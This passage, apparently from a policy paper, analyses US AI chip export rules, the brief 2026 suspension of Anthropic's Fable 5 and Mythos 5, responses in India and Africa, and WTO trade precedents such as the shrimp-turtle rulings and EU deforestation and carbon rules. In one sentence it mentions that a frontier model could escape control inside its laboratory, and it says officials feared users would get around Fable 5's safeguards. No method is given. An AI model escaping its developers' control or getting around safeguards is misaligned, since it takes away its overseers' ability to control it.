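India's semiconductor industry association warned that the rule would hold back the country's plans for AI hardware, according to CIO Insider's *India's AI hardware plans Could be Challenged by Planned Ban* (2025). In a study of US-India relations, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Indians who followed the subject expected the rule to limit American investment in Indian data centres and the development of models in India. An executive at an American chip company told its researchers that India would soon reach the cap, since about 17,000 next-generation chips would use it up.

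Other Indians were less worried. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) noted that the public programme then planned only 10,000 to 18,000 chips, and that a single approved Indian company could eventually own about three times as many H100s as the world's largest public AI cluster. Some of the alarm also came from a misreading. Outlook Business described the cap as 50,000 chips a year, a much looser limit than the actual 50,000 over three years.

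Later events suggest that the cap would have mattered. India's public pool had grown to about 38,000 chips by late 2025. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reports that in August 2026 the engineering company Larsen & Toubro won an order to build a Chennai facility with 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips. By the chip executive's figures, that site alone would have used more than half of India's allowance. An approved company could have built it outside the cap, but India's growth would have depended on an arrangement that Washington could end.

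Most African states were in the middle tier, and a few were under embargo. Nairametrics' *Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kick against new rule limiting global access* (2025) told Nigerian readers that a rule aimed at China would also limit their country's access to chips. A commentary in ITWeb Africa urged African nations to remain "participants—not spectators" as the world split into technological tiers.

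The cap would probably have affected few African buyers before 2027. At the H100 price used earlier, a country would have had to spend about $1.6 billion on chips to reach it, and a single customer could have spent $53 million a year without a licence. African countries had better grounds to object to the ranking itself, because a foreign agency had placed each of them in a tier without consulting them and would decide alone how many chips each could have after 2027.

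### What replaced the rule

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. American companies and allied governments had protested the rule. Middle-tier countries gained from the decision, but it is hard to know how much their complaints influenced it compared with those of the companies that wanted to sell to them.

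Washington then turned to agreements with individual governments. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* expected these to help the industry grow but to make smuggling to China easier, because controls would vary by country. India's 2026 trade deal with the United States eased its access to advanced chips, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T. Such agreements favour states with markets, minerals or money, and a government such as Malawi's has much less to offer in return. Under a published cap, it at least knew what it could buy.

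In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and federal agencies help with finance. One declared aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The order set no safety test for the buyer's government. The programme could bring Kenya more computing power than it would otherwise get, but a country that took the whole package from one group of suppliers would find it hard to replace any part of it later.

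BIS (2026) issued the new rule on chips on 19 November 2026, saying it wanted to stop anyone from getting around existing export limits by remotely using chips in third-country data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

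Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. Even if Malaysian law allows this, the data centre has 90 days to obtain an American licence, or it may "face future export restrictions".

According to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), BIS also named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion" and now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any of them. India, Kenya and Nigeria are not on the list. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get advanced chips without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs, though both need a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

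BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. The Malaysian government can comment, but by then its companies will already have been following the rule for weeks. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which officials had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Chips take months to deliver and last for years, so a buyer has some warning when a government changes its export rules, but access to a model can end the same day. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse.

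Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

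Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. It argued that the weakness was narrow, that other companies' models could already do what the government was worried about, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with fair procedures and technical evidence.

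Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account of the danger deserves some caution. Its complaint about procedure is stronger, because readers can judge it without knowing how serious the weakness was. Buchanan and Keohane would require public reasons for such a decision, but the only reason available to a foreign hospital that lost its software on 12 June was "national security".

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a tighter safeguard that would also block more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote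 that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but he did not mention the interests of other countries with millions of users.

Mythos 5 stayed with selected American organisations for longer. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T, Indian partners in Project Glasswing still had only an earlier model in mid-August. Anthropic has since opened the wider access programmes described above. Besides issuing the June order, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

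### The Indian argument over self-reliance

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and many Indians took the order as a warning. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models and a proposal for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion). Each year's funding would be nearly five times the government's total allocation for its existing AI programme.

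The government's own response was more modest. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites an Economic Times report that the government had asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to fill them. Officials wanted more data centres in India and more ability to develop and run AI with Indian staff and equipment.

Data centres in India would not have helped the country much in June. Anthropic already serves some Indian customers from rented servers in India, but the order restricted access by the user's nationality, so Indians could not use even a model running in Mumbai. India would have needed its own model or one that someone had already downloaded.

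Yadav (2026), who teaches at a business school in Mumbai, argues in *The fable lesson* that it would be a mistake for India to try to match the best AI models. He says India lacks the computing power and domestic chip industry to do so, and that trying would draw money away from what it does well. He would rather India use the size of its market as leverage, since no large AI company can ignore it, while buying from several countries and building cheaper models for Indian languages, farming and health. Subsidised computing costs Indian start-ups about 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, compared with $2.50 to $3 elsewhere.

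He is right about the cost of chasing the frontier, but less convincing about market size. Anthropic did not want to leave India. It opened an office in Bengaluru and has hired three senior people there this year. The order came from the American government, which does not lose revenue when an Indian bank cancels a subscription. India's market gives it influence over Washington only indirectly, through companies that lobby for their customers or trade talks where chips are one item among many. These routes can help India get better terms over months, but they cannot protect it from an order that takes effect the same evening.

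Yadav quotes Saket Dandotia, an Indian founder whose business the suspension disrupted, as saying that diversification "buys time, but it does not buy independence". That time may be enough for most users. A hospital that can switch to another model within a day is only inconvenienced, but one that has built its records system around a single model might lose weeks of work.

African governments had identified the same danger before June. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica. South Africa took the same view in a draft it withdrew in April because the AI tools used to help write it had invented some of its citations. The four countries have smaller markets and far fewer chips than India, so they can't respond as India might and would have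 to rely on switching suppliers.

### Chinese models and the Chinese-led organisation

Customers can already switch to Chinese AI. During the suspension, the start-up Lindy moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Chinese open-weight models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. Cost also played a part, since these models are much cheaper than Anthropic's. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese companies already supply parts of the technology that AI needs in several African countries, often for less than Western competitors.

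How much independence a country gains depends on who runs the model. If a clinic in Lusaka pays a Chinese company to run DeepSeek on servers in China, it has exchanged one foreign supplier for another. If it pays a South African host to run the same model, it can switch hosts when that one raises its prices or closes. If the Zambian government downloads the model to its own machines, neither Washington nor Beijing can take that copy back. A server with eight H100s, which costs about $250,000 at the earlier price, can run many open-weight models.

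But the downloaded copy does not improve, and its Chinese developer may keep the next version closed. The server's chips are also American-designed, and their eventual replacements will be too unless Zambia can buy Chinese ones. China has also used export controls for political purposes, notably on rare earth metals in 2025. Open-weight models therefore protect a country well against a sudden cut-off, but much less well against falling behind over several years.

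China's diplomatic offer is separate from access to its models. The founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 states signed in July 2026, comes with promises of training and infrastructure. Chen quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, telling a Shanghai audience that governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning" and that his country was ready to develop AI with others, including China. A poor state could benefit from membership, and perhaps have a bigger part in writing rules than it has had elsewhere. But it can download a Chinese model without joining, and joining will not oblige Chinese companies to keep publishing models. Members would be in a stronger position if the organisation guaranteed them access in writing, with notice before any change.

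Even without such a guarantee, having two possible suppliers helps a buyer bargain. A Kenyan ministry that can credibly turn to China should get better terms from American companies, and vice versa. That advantage shrinks if one side demands exclusivity, as BIS did when it required approved data-centre companies to give up Chinese chips and networking equipment. A Kenyan company with a network full of Huawei equipment would have had to pay to replace it before it could qualify.

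American critics of the Diffusion Rule argued that buyers could turn to China instead. *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion*, published by From the New World, warned that the United States risked surrendering the developing world's AI infrastructure to China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected middle-tier states to reduce their reliance on Washington gradually. After the June order, *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also predicted that countries would build their own models or look for less restrictive partners. These writers care mostly about American influence, but their prediction also matters for safety, because a club loses much of its power to set standards if its conditions drive buyers to suppliers that impose none.

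### Whether access controls hold poor countries back

The broader charge is that controls on access keep poor countries underdeveloped. A country that can't buy enough chips trains few engineers and builds few companies. It remains a customer for foreign models, and its lack of an AI industry is then taken as a reason it doesn't need more chips. On this view, the controls would be harmful even if the officials who wrote them cared only about safety, because rich countries built their AI industries without such limits.

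Defenders of these limits can reply that chips are seldom what a poor country lacks most. With 600 million Africans still without electricity, a generous chip allowance would go largely unused, and the Diffusion Rule would have left most African universities and hospitals free to buy what they could afford. This argument is good for Malawi in 2026 but weaker for India, or for Kenya in ten years. A cap that has no effect when a government accepts it can later hold the country back just as it starts to catch up, so any cap should rise automatically with demand, without requiring a decision in Washington.

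Open-weight models raise a similar dispute, with the added claim that restricting them can make the world less safe. Researchers in Nairobi or Chennai can examine an open-weight model closely and test it in Swahili or Tamil without permission. Defenders of local banks and power grids can keep using it whatever happens abroad. Restrictions may also push people towards models that nobody supervises. Anthropic monitors how people use Fable 5 and can close the accounts of those who misuse it, but the developer of a downloaded model cannot. Some of the users who left in June therefore moved from a supervised model to ones that can be run unsupervised. Moving users in that direction works against the purpose of a safety measure, although there is no evidence that misuse rose as a result, and most of these users were surely ordinary businesses.

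Supporters of these limits reply that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and that a skilled user can remove its safeguards. Criminals would then have its full abilities as soon as defenders did.

Which side is right depends on what the model can do. If models of similar ability are already free to download, withholding one more gives little protection and leaves laboratories in poorer countries worse off. BIS accepted this reasoning in the Diffusion Rule, which exempted published models and raised the threshold for controlling closed ones whenever a better open model appeared. CSIS noted that this would have given middle-tier countries a reason to build on open models to escape the controls. The case for withholding a model is much stronger when it is well beyond anything public. But an American restriction would lose most of its effect if Chinese developers published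 a comparable model a few months later, so a limit on open release needs both countries' agreement.

### How far the charge fits

The philosophers' idea of domination describes the June order better than the charge of regulatory imperialism does. The order applied to British and Japanese users as much as to Nigerian ones, and it contained no rule for foreign states to adopt. Nothing Nigeria could have done, such as passing a law or inspecting a laboratory, would have restored access. Both Pettit and Lovett would object that one official letter cut off people in every country, without published criteria or an appeal open to them. Rich allies were dominated too, but they have more ways to recover. Japan can raise the matter with the president and pay for its own models, while Malawi can do neither.

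The Diffusion Rule comes closer to regulatory imperialism, because it set conditions on how foreign data centres were run and asked governments for assurances in return for more chips. Middle-tier states had no vote on those conditions, and the most important one, the limit on training, did not apply to American companies at home. The rule's defenders could fairly answer that the United States had no obligation to sell chips to anyone. That argument holds when buyers have other suppliers, but Nvidia had few competitors in 2025, and BIS also claimed authority over chips made abroad with American technology.

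The November 2026 rule best fits the charge of regulatory imperialism. It tells a company in Malaysia which customers it may serve because of the contest between the United States and China, and it exempts American companies from part of the burden. It does little to protect Malaysians from dangerous AI. The United States has a serious reason for the rule, since limiting chip sales to Chinese companies does little if they can rent the same chips in another country. But this national security reason explains only why Washington wants the rule, and Malaysia may see its own security differently.

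Each of these measures could have been fairer and still served its purpose. The November rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, while hospitals, banks and grid operators abroad had no notice in June. A standing exemption for such users, or even two weeks to move to another model, would have let the government act against an urgent danger while sparing people who had nothing to do with it.

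## Environmental conditions on imports from developing countries

Malaysia, which the November chip rule directly affects, had already challenged an American trade condition. In 1996 the United States stopped importing wild-caught shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. The two appeal rulings that followed are probably still the best guide to when a country may lawfully use its market to change another country's laws. The EU now sets conditions on imports of goods linked to deforestation and carbon-heavy goods such as steel, and in 2023 an Indonesian minister called the EU's rules "regulatory imperialism".

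### The American ban on shrimp

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. A turtle excluder device is a grid with an opening that lets turtles escape while the shrimp pass through. In 1987, US regulations required American trawlers to use these devices or shorten their tows. In 1989, Congress barred shrimp imports from countries without comparable protection. Officials at first applied this law only to 14 countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but in December 1995 an American court ordered them to apply it worldwide by May 1996.

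Under the shrimp import ban, the State Department certified countries instead of boats, so a Thai trawler with the same turtle excluder device as an American one could not sell its catch in the United States unless Thailand was certified. Farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles were exempt.

WTO rules generally forbid import bans. *US Shrimp*, a legal commentary on the dispute, explains that the United States did not explicitly deny breaking that rule but relied on the general exceptions in the GATT, the main treaty on trade in goods. One exception covers measures "necessary" to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Another covers measures that relate to conserving exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts its own producers. A measure that fits an exception must still satisfy the opening clause, which forbids disguised restrictions on trade and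 arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

### Why the United States lost and then won

In October 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted the aim of the ban. It found that the turtles were an exhaustible resource and that these species swam in American waters, which gave the United States a sufficient connection to them. The devices worked, and American trawlers had to follow much the same rule. But the ban failed under the opening clause because of how officials had applied the ban.

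The first fault was that officials applied the law too rigidly. Congress had asked for comparable protection, but officials certified only countries that required the devices, and ignored other measures to protect turtles. The judges objected to using an embargo to make other countries adopt "essentially the same" programme as the United States without considering conditions in those countries. They also found it hard to reconcile the aim of protecting turtles with a ban on shrimp that uncertified countries had caught using the devices.

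The United States had also treated its trading partners unequally. It negotiated a turtle treaty with Latin American countries but proposed nothing to the four complainants until the ban was in force. The 14 countries near the Caribbean had three years to adapt, while everyone else had four months and much less technical help. India told the judges that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The American government answered that the devices had since improved, but this did not help officials who had to pass a law and equip a whole fleet by May.

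The judges also criticised the certification procedure. An applicant had no formal hearing and no right of appeal. A rejected country received no notice or reasons, and found out by looking for its name on the published list. The WTO later said that the United States lost the case because it discriminated between members, not because it tried to protect the environment.

The State Department revised its guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even without turtle excluder devices, and officials had to explain a preliminary refusal and suggest remedies. The United States also joined and helped pay for talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia still objected that its access depended on a policy the United States had prescribed alone, and that Malaysian boats mostly trawled for fish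 and caught shrimp only incidentally.

In October 2001 the WTO Appellate Body ruled against Malaysia. It considered such conditions common in measures that the exceptions allow, and thought that "comparable in effectiveness" left each country enough freedom to design its own programme. The United States had to make serious efforts to negotiate, comparable to those it had made in Latin America, but it did not have to reach an agreement, since requiring one would have given every other party a veto. The Appellate Body also rejected a lower WTO panel's suggestion that the United States owed more because of its wealth and influence.

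The two rulings entitle a weaker state to serious talks and fair consideration of its circumstances, but give it no control over the outcome. That would meet Lovett's standard far better than Pettit's.

The practical results are mixed. The State Department's list in the Federal Register (2026) certifies 12 countries for turtle programmes comparable to the American one, most of them developing countries, including Nigeria, Gabon and Honduras. None of the four complainants is on the list, so the United States accepts only their farmed shrimp. Boats that use the devices in uncertified countries can now qualify separately, but their government must first show that it can monitor them, which is easier for Australia than for Pakistan. Only fisheries in Australia and French Guiana currently qualify this way.

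Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the embargo had a negligible effect on India's shrimp exports and that the devices cost little. They were more worried about the precedent, because the rulings confirmed that a WTO member could act alone in this way.

### A ban on AI from uncertified states

Trager and colleagues discuss the legality of their plan in an appendix, where they say that trade controls on AI would probably be lawful "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI".

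AI is not an exhaustible natural resource, so a safety club could not use the exception that covered the turtles. It would probably have to show that its ban was "necessary" to protect life or health, a stricter requirement. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider how important the protected interest is, how much the measure contributes to protecting it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

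A club's aim would rate highly on importance, since few interests rank above preventing mass deaths. How much its measure contributed to that aim would depend on the target. Closing rich markets to a reckless frontier developer would cut its income and give its government a reason to regulate it, but closing them to a country with no such developer would prevent almost no harm. The wider version of the plan also covers goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chain. A Ugandan shirt is no more dangerous because the factory planned its shifts with an uncertified model, so this ban could protect people only by putting pressure on the uncertified government.

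The obvious less restrictive alternative is to test companies or models instead of states. A careful firm in an uncertified country would resemble a Thai trawler whose nets let turtles escape, and the WTO's Appellate Body criticized the exclusion of such trawlers in 1998. Defenders of the plan have a fairly good answer, which is that an inspector can check a net for an escape opening, but a frontier model can be stolen or escape control inside the laboratory before there is any product to test. Someone with legal authority therefore has to supervise the laboratory, and that is usually the state. But this answer applies only to countries where companies train frontier models, so it doesn't justify excluding a Nairobi firm that adapts a certified American model.

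A ban that passed the necessity test could still fail under the opening clause, as an American ban on online gambling did in 2005. The WTO's judges accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States lost in part because it could not show that it applied the ban to domestic companies taking online bets on horse races. A government that shut out foreign AI but did not regulate its own laboratories would be in the same position. The club would also have to certify states whose rules differed from its own but were equally effective. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the option of refusing a certificate to any state that had not copied the trade bans into its own law.

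Trager and colleagues also rely on international standards, which WTO rules favour as a basis for technical requirements on products. Their proposed organization could write such standards, but WTO rules would count it as an international body for this purpose only if all WTO members could join. The rules would not favour standards written by a club of like-minded states that admitted others by invitation, so the organization's founders have a practical reason to open membership to every WTO member.

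Another possible defence is the GATT's security exception, which lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but mainly in connection with nuclear materials, arms supplies, or war and other emergencies in international relations. Since 2019, WTO panels have insisted on checking whether such an emergency exists, while the United States maintains that each government decides for itself. General concern about what a foreign laboratory might build in three years would be hard to present as an emergency. If everyone accepted the American view, the exception would cover almost any AI restriction, and trade law would give weaker states no protection.

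The ban on quantitative restrictions applies to exports too, so a club that withheld chips would also need an exception for its export restrictions. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, warns that export controls on advanced chips could violate the trade norm against discrimination, although trade agreements make exceptions for health, privacy and national security. She finds that such policies tend to help countries that already have the largest technology companies. Judges therefore have reason to look closely at who gains from a restriction justified on safety grounds.

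Even a strong case might not help a developing country much. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the dispute unresolved by appealing, unless both sides have accepted an alternative. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won the gambling case against the United States, but the United States kept its restrictions. In 2007 Antigua obtained the right to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year, which is of little use to a country that imports most of what it consumes.

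Trade disputes are also slow to resolve. The shrimp exporters waited almost two and a half years after the worldwide ban for the first appeal ruling. An AI company shut out of its main market for that long would probably go out of business before it could benefit from a favorable ruling.

### AI sold as an online service

The shrimp case concerned physical goods, but customers mostly access AI over the internet. Trager and colleagues assume that international trade law applies to AI, though they concede in a footnote that this is debatable given the lack of specific agreements.

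A car or a phone with AI inside is a good, and the GATT covers it. A Lisbon company that pays to use a model on a server in Nairobi is buying a service, which comes under a separate treaty, the GATS. Under the GATS, a government promises to open its market to foreign suppliers only in the sectors it has listed. Most WTO members wrote their lists in the 1990s. A list may include "data processing" or "computer services", but lawyers could dispute whether those terms cover a model that writes contracts or reads X-rays.

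In 2009 the WTO's judges decided that China's promise of access for the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold online, though China argued that it meant physical discs. A panel could likewise read older promises to cover AI. The GATS also generally forbids favouring one foreign country's suppliers over another's, even in sectors where a country has made no promises, so a club that admitted certified states and excluded others would usually still need an exception. The GATS has one for measures that protect life and health, with a similar ban on arbitrary discrimination.

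Trade rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. If a developer in India publishes a model for free and a hospital in France downloads it, no physical good crosses the border and there may be no sale. A club could still forbid the hospital to use the model, and India might struggle to identify a trade rule that the ban broke.

Trager and colleagues are therefore probably right that a well-designed ban could be lawful, at least against states that host frontier developers and refuse to regulate them. Their wider ban on goods with uncertified AI in the supply chain looks much less likely to be lawful.

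### The EU's deforestation law

The EU's deforestation regulation is a recent example of a condition that requires companies to trace products back through their supply chains. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if none came from land deforested or degraded after 31 December 2020. Importers must also supply the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced.

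Airlangga Hartarto, then Indonesia's chief economic minister, is the clearest case of a senior official calling such rules "regulatory imperialism". The phrase appeared in a Tempo headline on 5 June 2023, *Airlangga Meets Jokowi, Talks about European Regulatory Imperialism*. Three days later, Reuters published an interview with him, *Indonesia accuses EU of 'regulatory imperialism' with deforestation law* (Suroyo, Sulaiman and Teresia, 2023). The Reuters headline ties the phrase to the deforestation law, but he applied it to EU rules in general, just after complaining about the carbon charge. He also objected that Europe was putting up trade barriers while negotiating a trade agreement with Indonesia, and that it would not recognise Indonesia's own standards for sustainable palm oil and timber.

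Airlangga's main argument was that the EU's deforestation law would burden small farmers. He put the number affected at 15 to 17 million, according to PwC's *EU Deforestation-free Regulation can hinder Indonesia's exports* (2023). A palm farmer with two hectares usually sells to a trader, who mixes the fruit with many neighbours' fruit before it reaches a mill. If one farmer in the batch can't show where the fruit grew, the mill can't sell the oil to Europe. The easiest solution for a European buyer is to deal only with large plantations. Airlangga called the law "pro-conglomerate" in an interview with POLITICO, which the trade magazine Sawit Indonesia reprinted.

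Some of his opponents on forest policy agreed with him on this point. PwC's *EU deforestation rules ineffective* quotes an Indonesian activist who expected smallholders to drop out of the supply chain unless the EU gave them support and incentives. Her agreement is good evidence because she had no interest in protecting the palm oil industry from criticism.

His estimate of the losses is less convincing. In June he told Reuters that the law would affect about €6 billion ($6.4 billion) of exports a year. In July he warned of losses of up to $7 billion. Indonesia could lose that much only if Europe stopped buying the affected goods entirely and no other country bought any of them.

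The cost of mapping the farms may also be modest. At a hypothetical $10 per farm, mapping 17 million farms would cost $170 million, less than 3% of the value of one year's affected exports. Missing land titles and traders who keep no records are harder problems. The EU could have paid for the mapping before it set a deadline, as the United States had helped Caribbean fleets with their nets.

The EU denied that it was singling anyone out. Aqil (2023) reports in *Deforestation regulation no ban on a country or commodity, EU says* that an official at the EU's Jakarta delegation said the law did not ban any country or commodity and was meant to create a deforestation-free supply chain. A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the rules would not discriminate or serve as disguised trade restrictions, which is almost the wording of the GATT's opening clause. The same duties apply to European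 beef and timber, but the EU has little primary forest left to clear and grows almost no palm oil or cocoa, so an equal rule burdens its farmers less.

*European Union Deforestation-Free Regulation* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, argues that Europe's efforts must not come at the expense of existing environmental agreements and the multilateral trading system. The shrimp rulings support part of this, since they would require serious talks with Indonesia before enforcement, but not Indonesia's consent.

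The EU has postponed the law twice and changed it several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The law enters into force; large companies must comply from 30 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | First delay, to 30 December 2025 |
| May 2025 | The Commission ranks countries by risk; Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are "standard", and only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia are "high" |
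| December 2025 | Second delay, to 30 December 2026, and to mid-2027 for most small companies; fewer companies have to file full statements |
| July 2026 | The Commission drops leather and some other products from the list, and adds soluble coffee and certain palm oil derivatives from 30 December 2027 |

At the end of October the law was still due to take effect on 30 December 2026 "after several setbacks", according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). Indonesia gained two years and avoided the "high" ranking it had feared, which would have meant more inspections. It is less clear whether its complaints caused the delays, because European companies and several EU governments had also asked for more time, and the Commission justified the second delay largely by the limits of its computer system.

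The simplifications help some farmers more than others. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) describes a simpler declaration for "micro and small primary operators". Producers qualify only if they are in a country that the EU ranks as low-risk and put their own produce on the European market. A forest owner in Austria can meet both conditions, but a palm farmer in Sumatra meets neither, because Indonesia is not ranked as low-risk and the farmer's crop reaches Europe through a trader and a mill. The EU thus gave its own small producers much of the relief that Airlangga had wanted for Indonesia's.

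### The carbon border charge

European steel and cement makers have to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If they moved production to places where emissions are free, Europe would lose jobs and global emissions would not fall. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism therefore puts a similar cost on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. Since 1 January 2026 they have also owed money for them, and they will pay the first year's bill in 2027.

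Suppose an Indian mill ships 1,000 tonnes of steel to a German importer, and making each tonne released 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Assume a European permit costs €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, close to its price in early 2026. European mills still receive some permits free, so importers get a matching discount. If the free amount is based on 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the discount in 2026 is 97.5% of that, or 1.365 tonnes. The importer must pay for the other 1.135 tonnes per tonne of steel, or €85,125 for the shipment. If the steel sells for €600 a tonne, the charge adds about 14% to its price.

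The discount shrinks each year and ends in 2034. A mill that emits only 1.4 tonnes pays much less by the same calculation.

| Charge on 1,000 tonnes of steel, at €75 per permit | Mill emitting 2.5 tonnes | Mill emitting 1.4 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | €85,125 | €2,625 |
| 2034 | €187,500 | €105,000 |

A German mill with the same emissions would have to buy permits for the same amount, so the charge comes fairly close to binding domestic and foreign producers equally. The importer can also deduct any carbon price paid in the country of production. If India charged its mill €10 for each tonne emitted, the bill for the dirtier shipment in 2034 would fall by €25,000, and India would keep that money. This gives governments a strong incentive to adopt a carbon price, because otherwise Europe collects the revenue. India is now setting up a carbon market, although it has its own reasons for doing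 so.

India objects that this overrides common but differentiated responsibilities, the climate principle mentioned earlier. Indians emit far less per person than Europeans, and under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own targets. The charge ignores both facts by treating a tonne of emissions from Odisha like a tonne from the Ruhr. The EU can reply that a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. That is a reason to cut emissions in Odisha, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the cuts, and the charge assigns the cost to the producer and its customers.

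Indonesia has a similar concern on a smaller scale. Indonesia Business Post's *EU Deforestation Law will affect logistics, Minister Airlangga says* (2023) reports that Minister Airlangga described the charge as a risk to the country's iron and steel exports.

African governments also argue that they did little to cause climate change and have few officials to document emissions. Importers without verified figures from a mill must use official default values, which include a mark-up. They can therefore pay as much on goods from a clean mill with poor records as on goods from a dirty one. South Africa has had a carbon tax since 2019, but generous allowances keep what companies pay far below the official rate, and importers can deduct only the amount paid.

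### How much the carbon charge might cost

Estimates of the losses differ widely, mostly because they are based on different charges. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published its figures in July 2021, the same month the Commission proposed the law, so it had to guess the final design. In its model of the world economy, the charge reduced developing countries' exports in the affected industries by 1.4% at a carbon price of $44 a tonne and by 2.4% at $88. The permit price in the worked example is close to $88.

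UNCTAD also estimated that a European carbon border charge of $44 a tonne would reduce developing countries' income by $5.9 billion and raise developed countries' income by $2.5 billion. The charge would cut the share of Europe's emission reductions that leaked abroad from 13.3% to 5.2%, but would lower the world's emissions by only about 0.1%. The income changes are small relative to the world economy, but the estimates support one of the critics' points, that poorer countries lose and richer ones gain from a measure that does little for the climate by itself.

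In 2023, the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics made a much more alarming estimate, that a carbon price of €87 could reduce Africa's GDP by 0.91%, or about $25 billion at 2021 levels. Akinwumi Adesina, then president of the African Development Bank, repeated the $25 billion figure later that year, describing the loss as a direct result of the EU's charge.

Today's charge could hardly do that much damage. At €87 a tonne, it would reach $25 billion only if producing the exports had released roughly 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a sixth of Africa's emissions from fossil fuels. A fall in GDP can differ from the amount charged, but Africa sells Europe far too little steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser for a loss on that scale to be plausible. The study's largest effects, a 5.7% fall in exports to the EU and a 1.1% fall in GDP, come from a scenario in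 which the charge covers all imports. Its estimates for single products are more useful for now, and include falls of up to 13.9% in African aluminium exports to the EU and 8.2% in iron and steel.

The wider scenario is possible because the EU can extend the list. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding about 180 products made largely of steel or aluminium. An African government that accepts a narrow rule now has no vote on how far the EU later extends it.

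### What the EU has conceded

The EU has kept the charge but made compliance easier. A 2025 reform exempted importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. The Commission expected this to free about 90% of importers while keeping about 99% of the emissions under the charge. Small exporters in poor countries benefit if their European customers are also small.

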